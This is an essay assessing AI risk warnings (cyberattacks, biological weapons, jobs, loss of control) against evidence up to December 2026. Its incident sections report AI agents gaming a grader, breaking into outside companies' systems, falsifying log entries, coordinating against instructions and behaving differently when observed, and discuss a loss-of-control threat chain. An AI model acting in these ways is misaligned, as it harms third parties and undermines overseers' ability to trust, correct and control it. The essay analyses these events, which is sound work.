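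Maas similarly concludes from his other cases that governments found it easier to abandon a technology when its development was long and uncertain, offered no profitable uses along the way and depended on a single institution. By contrast, AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it, and many organisations are competing to make the next one.

Restraint also has to last. Changing Lanes presents mustard gas as a success for restraint, because countries agreed to outlaw chemical weapons in 1925, only eight years after Germany first used the gas in battle. But that treaty banned only the use of poison gas, so countries kept making and storing it, and Iraq used mustard gas against Iran in the 1980s.

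## AI risk arguments tested against the signs

"AI risk" covers several claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another. Four common warnings are easier to check when worded as predictions:

- Cyberattacks: over the next two years, attackers who use AI will break into clearly more organisations than they would have managed without it.
- Biological weapons: AI will enable people with no laboratory training to make a dangerous virus that they could not have made using the internet alone.
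- Lost jobs: employment will fall in the occupations whose work AI does best, compared with other occupations.
- Loss of control: an AI system will act against people's interests, and they will be unable to correct or stop it.

The table shows how each warning rates on the seven signs, based on the evidence available in early December 2026. "Disputed" means the evidence is mixed or too limited to decide.

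| Sign | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Lost jobs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard of the same kind | Present | Present | Present | Disputed |
| Injury among the most exposed | Present | Absent | Disputed | Disputed |
| Specific mechanism | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed |
| Widespread exposure, hard to reverse | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Missing safety evidence | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Present |
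| Costly action | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Survival under testing | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

All four warnings involve widespread exposure, so this sign doesn't help rank them. Once a company publishes a model's files for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

### Cyberattacks

The warning about cyberattacks has the best evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had stopped what it called the first documented large cyberattack run mainly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. A year later such attacks were common enough that a government agency described them as a trend.

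On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering software flaws in huge numbers, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the agency's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The post is good evidence of harm, but because the rise began before Horne's forecast, it is poor evidence that the agency can predict harm.

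According to Martin's (2026) summary of the agency's post in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, automated attack tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

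The agency said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin's account doesn't count the attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) makes the bolder forecast that AI-powered attacks will hit Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, a claim that can be checked by the end of 2028.

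### Biological weapons

Biological weapons were a known hazard long before AI. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. People disagree about whether AI can give an amateur that kind of skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading chatbots with safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

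The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI were somewhat more successful at growing cells (69%, against 55% without) and got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

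For the three central tasks together, the plausible range extended up to a 2.35-fold increase in the success rate, from 6.6% to about 15%. An increase that large would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying. The trial therefore rules out a transformation in what amateurs could do with mid-2025 models, but not a worrying improvement.

The trial's relevance to later models depends on why participants failed. The chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Other difficulties were manual, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Better text won't remove those difficulties as quickly. Participants were also inexperienced with AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. However, they didn't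 have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case for newer systems.

Tests on paper seem to exaggerate the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Hong's participants had access to models from the same series while working in a real laboratory, and gained far less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biology among seven areas in which the company had disrupted misuse. This shows that some people attempt it, but not that the model's answers would have worked.

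Nobody is known to have been hurt by a weapon made with AI's help. That is only weak evidence against the warning, because such attacks have always been rare and the first one involving AI could be very large.

### Jobs

Hand-loom weaving is a clear precedent for machines destroying skilled work. An employer who can get a task done by software needs fewer people to do it, though it is harder to say whether software has begun to displace skilled workers in this way.

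Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found the best-known evidence that AI has already reduced employment for some workers. Using records from the largest American payroll company, they reported in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so trouble at particular companies can't easily explain the result. But technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose, which may have hurt junior programmers more than senior ones.

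Other studies, however, have found little effect on jobs so far. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records for 2023 and 2024. They found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Workers saved only about 3% of their time. In America, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, though firms seemed to be hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

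These findings are compatible. If firms respond to AI by not replacing juniors who leave, people looking for a first job will suffer first, and averages over all workers will hardly change. The Stanford result therefore deserves some weight as evidence of a small early injury. Most of this data comes from before companies had agents that could work alone for hours, so it is a weak guide to the next few years.

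Researchers with no stake in AI can check this warning against official statistics, which they can't do for most of the others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without further instructions. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, a similar organisation.

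OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. Each agent had to retrieve secret data from a program by using one specified weakness, but perhaps a third of the exercises were impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

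The agents had already found a shortcut to the secret data. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read the records of their work and reject answers reached by the shortcut. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

Some of this is close to what people who fear loss of control have predicted. Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then took part. Some gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Every example found was a small test.

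OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem also failed. The company wiped the software store on 6 July, after heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage, and restarted the experiments the next day. Within about 24 hours, agents were using the store to exchange messages again.

People did eventually stop the attack. Most of the leading agents shut down together on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators reported no wider ambition. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. However, OpenAI says agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, which was outside the period METR examined.

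### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests. The company later found a fourth case. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a contractor's mistake had left the connection open.

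In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

In July Anthropic accepted that explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind in September, after re-running the model from points in the original record with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

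The same assessment found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, although in most re-runs it carried on. Misconfigured tests don't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

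### How far the incidents support the larger claim

People would permanently lose control of AI systems only if the systems behaved in ways their makers don't want, concealed it, kept running where their makers couldn't reach them, withstood attempts to shut them down and gained enough power to do lasting damage. Before 2026, someone might have given each of these five steps an even chance of following the one before, which makes the whole sequence about 3% likely. If the incidents have established the first two steps, the probability rises to 12.5%.

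The numbers are invented, but they show why the incidents should shift a sceptic's view and why they are still far from proof. The first step has clearly happened. The second has happened only in part, because the agents at OpenAI were trying to fool an automated grader and left their plans where any human who looked could see them. There is little public evidence about the last three steps.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has written in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the agents coordinated towards "goals nobody had specified". Nobody had specified the attack itself, but the phrase is misleading about the reason for it, because in both companies' incidents the models were pursuing an exercise that somebody had set them. This is somewhat reassuring, as it suggests that better exercises and stricter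 limits would prevent many such cases. But a system doesn't need a grand ambition to evade its supervisors if evading them helps it finish ordinary work.

### Who is warning

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do.

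Like the biologists' pause in 1974, this sacrifice is better evidence that Coxon is sincere than that he is right. Public resignations are also a biased sample of employees' opinions, because those who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it.

Some employees who stayed agree with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Newport, who quotes him, found such statements from current employees more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's statement carries some weight because he knows the research and what he said could embarrass his employer. But no one can measure the chance of extinction, so his figure is a judgement that can't be checked as an experiment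 can.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the same time to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the research non-profit from which METR later grew. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

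Bengio has interests both in playing down the danger of AI and in stressing it. For years he played it down, and he now says he did so because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm (Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*). That admission makes his warnings more persuasive than if he had always been alarmed. But he also runs LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. Alarm about existing AI helps LawZero raise money, just as confidence in existing AI helps the companies that build it.

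### Alarm as advertising

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, including to investors. If the warnings lead to strict rules, those rules could also keep out smaller rivals that can't afford to comply.

The suspicion is reasonable when the warning comes from a company's chief executive. It fits Coxon badly, because he left before he could profit from a higher share price. The break-ins also had real victims, and they make poor advertising because few customers want to hear that a supplier's model broke into strangers' computers.

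State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic would have to explain this risk to the American financial regulator before selling shares to the public. The company's prospectus acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which discourages idle boasting but also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. The acknowledgement therefore adds little evidence that the danger is real.

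*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* complains that the companies selling AI admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions and say that a race forces them to continue. A company could believe its own warning and still carry on because it expects its rivals to do so, so its decision to continue doesn't show whether it believes the warning. The theory that these warnings are advertising, even if true, would show only that the company's words are worthless as evidence.

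### Who produces the evidence

The companies own most of the evidence about loss of control. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and had the right to remove confidential information from the published account. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they used a model that had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that these agents deceived them.

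These limits are serious, but the arrangement is far better than the one for leaded petrol, where a single industry-funded group did nearly all the research for decades. Outside scrutiny has already led to the discovery of one incident, Anthropic's fourth, which the company found while gathering records for METR. METR has agreed to investigate all four. It also wants investigators to establish which parts of a model's training cause such behaviour, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. Anthropic looked for a single cause in its own training and did not find one.

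The evidence about biology is more independent, but not fully. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for Hong's trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders did not control the design, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it hard to distort the result afterwards.

### Insurers

American life insurers avoided asbestos workers long before regulators acted, and some insurers are now preparing to avoid AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain liability policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. However, Munich Re and some underwriters at Lloyd's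 of London sell cover against AI failures.

The insurers worry mainly that many claims could arrive together. An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a fault in one AI system that caused 10,000 losses at once. This is a good reason to fear a shared weakness in widely used software, though it doesn't imply that such a fault is likely. Cyber insurance prices were still falling during 2025, which suggests that insurers did not then expect AI to cause a surge in claims.

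Insurance does not help in judging the warning about extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk even if it is high.

### The sceptics' best case

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, since organisations change slowly and dangerous uses require proof of reliability. They argue that a system would have to perform well in minor roles before anyone gave it important ones, so a serious tendency to misread its instructions would be discovered early.

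They also separate intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little damage if people restrict what it can reach, monitor its actions and keep other systems in reserve. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. They would rather make society resilient than try to stop AI's development.

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this view. The chatbots in Hong's trial had done well on written biology tests but helped beginners only slightly. Danish workers adopted AI quickly, with no measurable change in pay. The NCSC found that ordinary precautions would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Even the break-ins began with familiar failures, such as an internet connection left open by mistake.

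The incidents weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the assumption that people decide how much access a system gets, because the agents at OpenAI obtained access that nobody had granted. Handing over responsibility slowly and carefully offers less protection if a system can take access for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that better isolation could have prevented this, and Anthropic says much the same of its own cases. So the disagreement is partly about whether companies in a race will reliably do the tedious work of isolating their systems.

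The warning about recombinant DNA is the most useful precedent for sceptics of AI risk, because it also depended on a chain of unmeasured steps. But tests of the recombinant bacteria did not produce the feared infections, whereas tests of AI agents have so far produced deception, unauthorised access and cooperation against instructions. Biologists also used the same weakened strain for years, so a reassuring result stayed relevant, while AI companies replace their models every few months. The precedent is still a good reason to run more tests before concluding that the worst outcome is likely.

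### Where the signs fit badly

The seven signs come mostly from disputes about chemicals and drugs, which don't change over time. Asbestos was as harmful, fibre for fibre, in 1930 as in 1898, so each study added to the last. A finding about an AI model can be out of date within months, because the next model may behave better or worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

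People who receive the largest dose of a poison usually fall ill first, which is why injury among the most exposed was a good early sign of danger. Loss of control over AI may not follow this pattern. A system too weak to resist its makers would cause small, correctable incidents, while one strong enough to resist them might cause a single large one. The small incidents of 2026 could be like the first sick workers, or they could be ordinary faults that engineers find and fix in any new product.

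Two of the warnings also depend on criminals and terrorists, who, unlike a hazard such as lead, look for another way to cause harm when one is blocked. A defence that works against today's attack tools may therefore fail next year. The NCSC has said this of the current tools, which are easy to detect mainly because their designers have not yet tried to make them stealthy.

The greatest difficulty is that an AI model, unlike asbestos dust, can respond to being tested. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.
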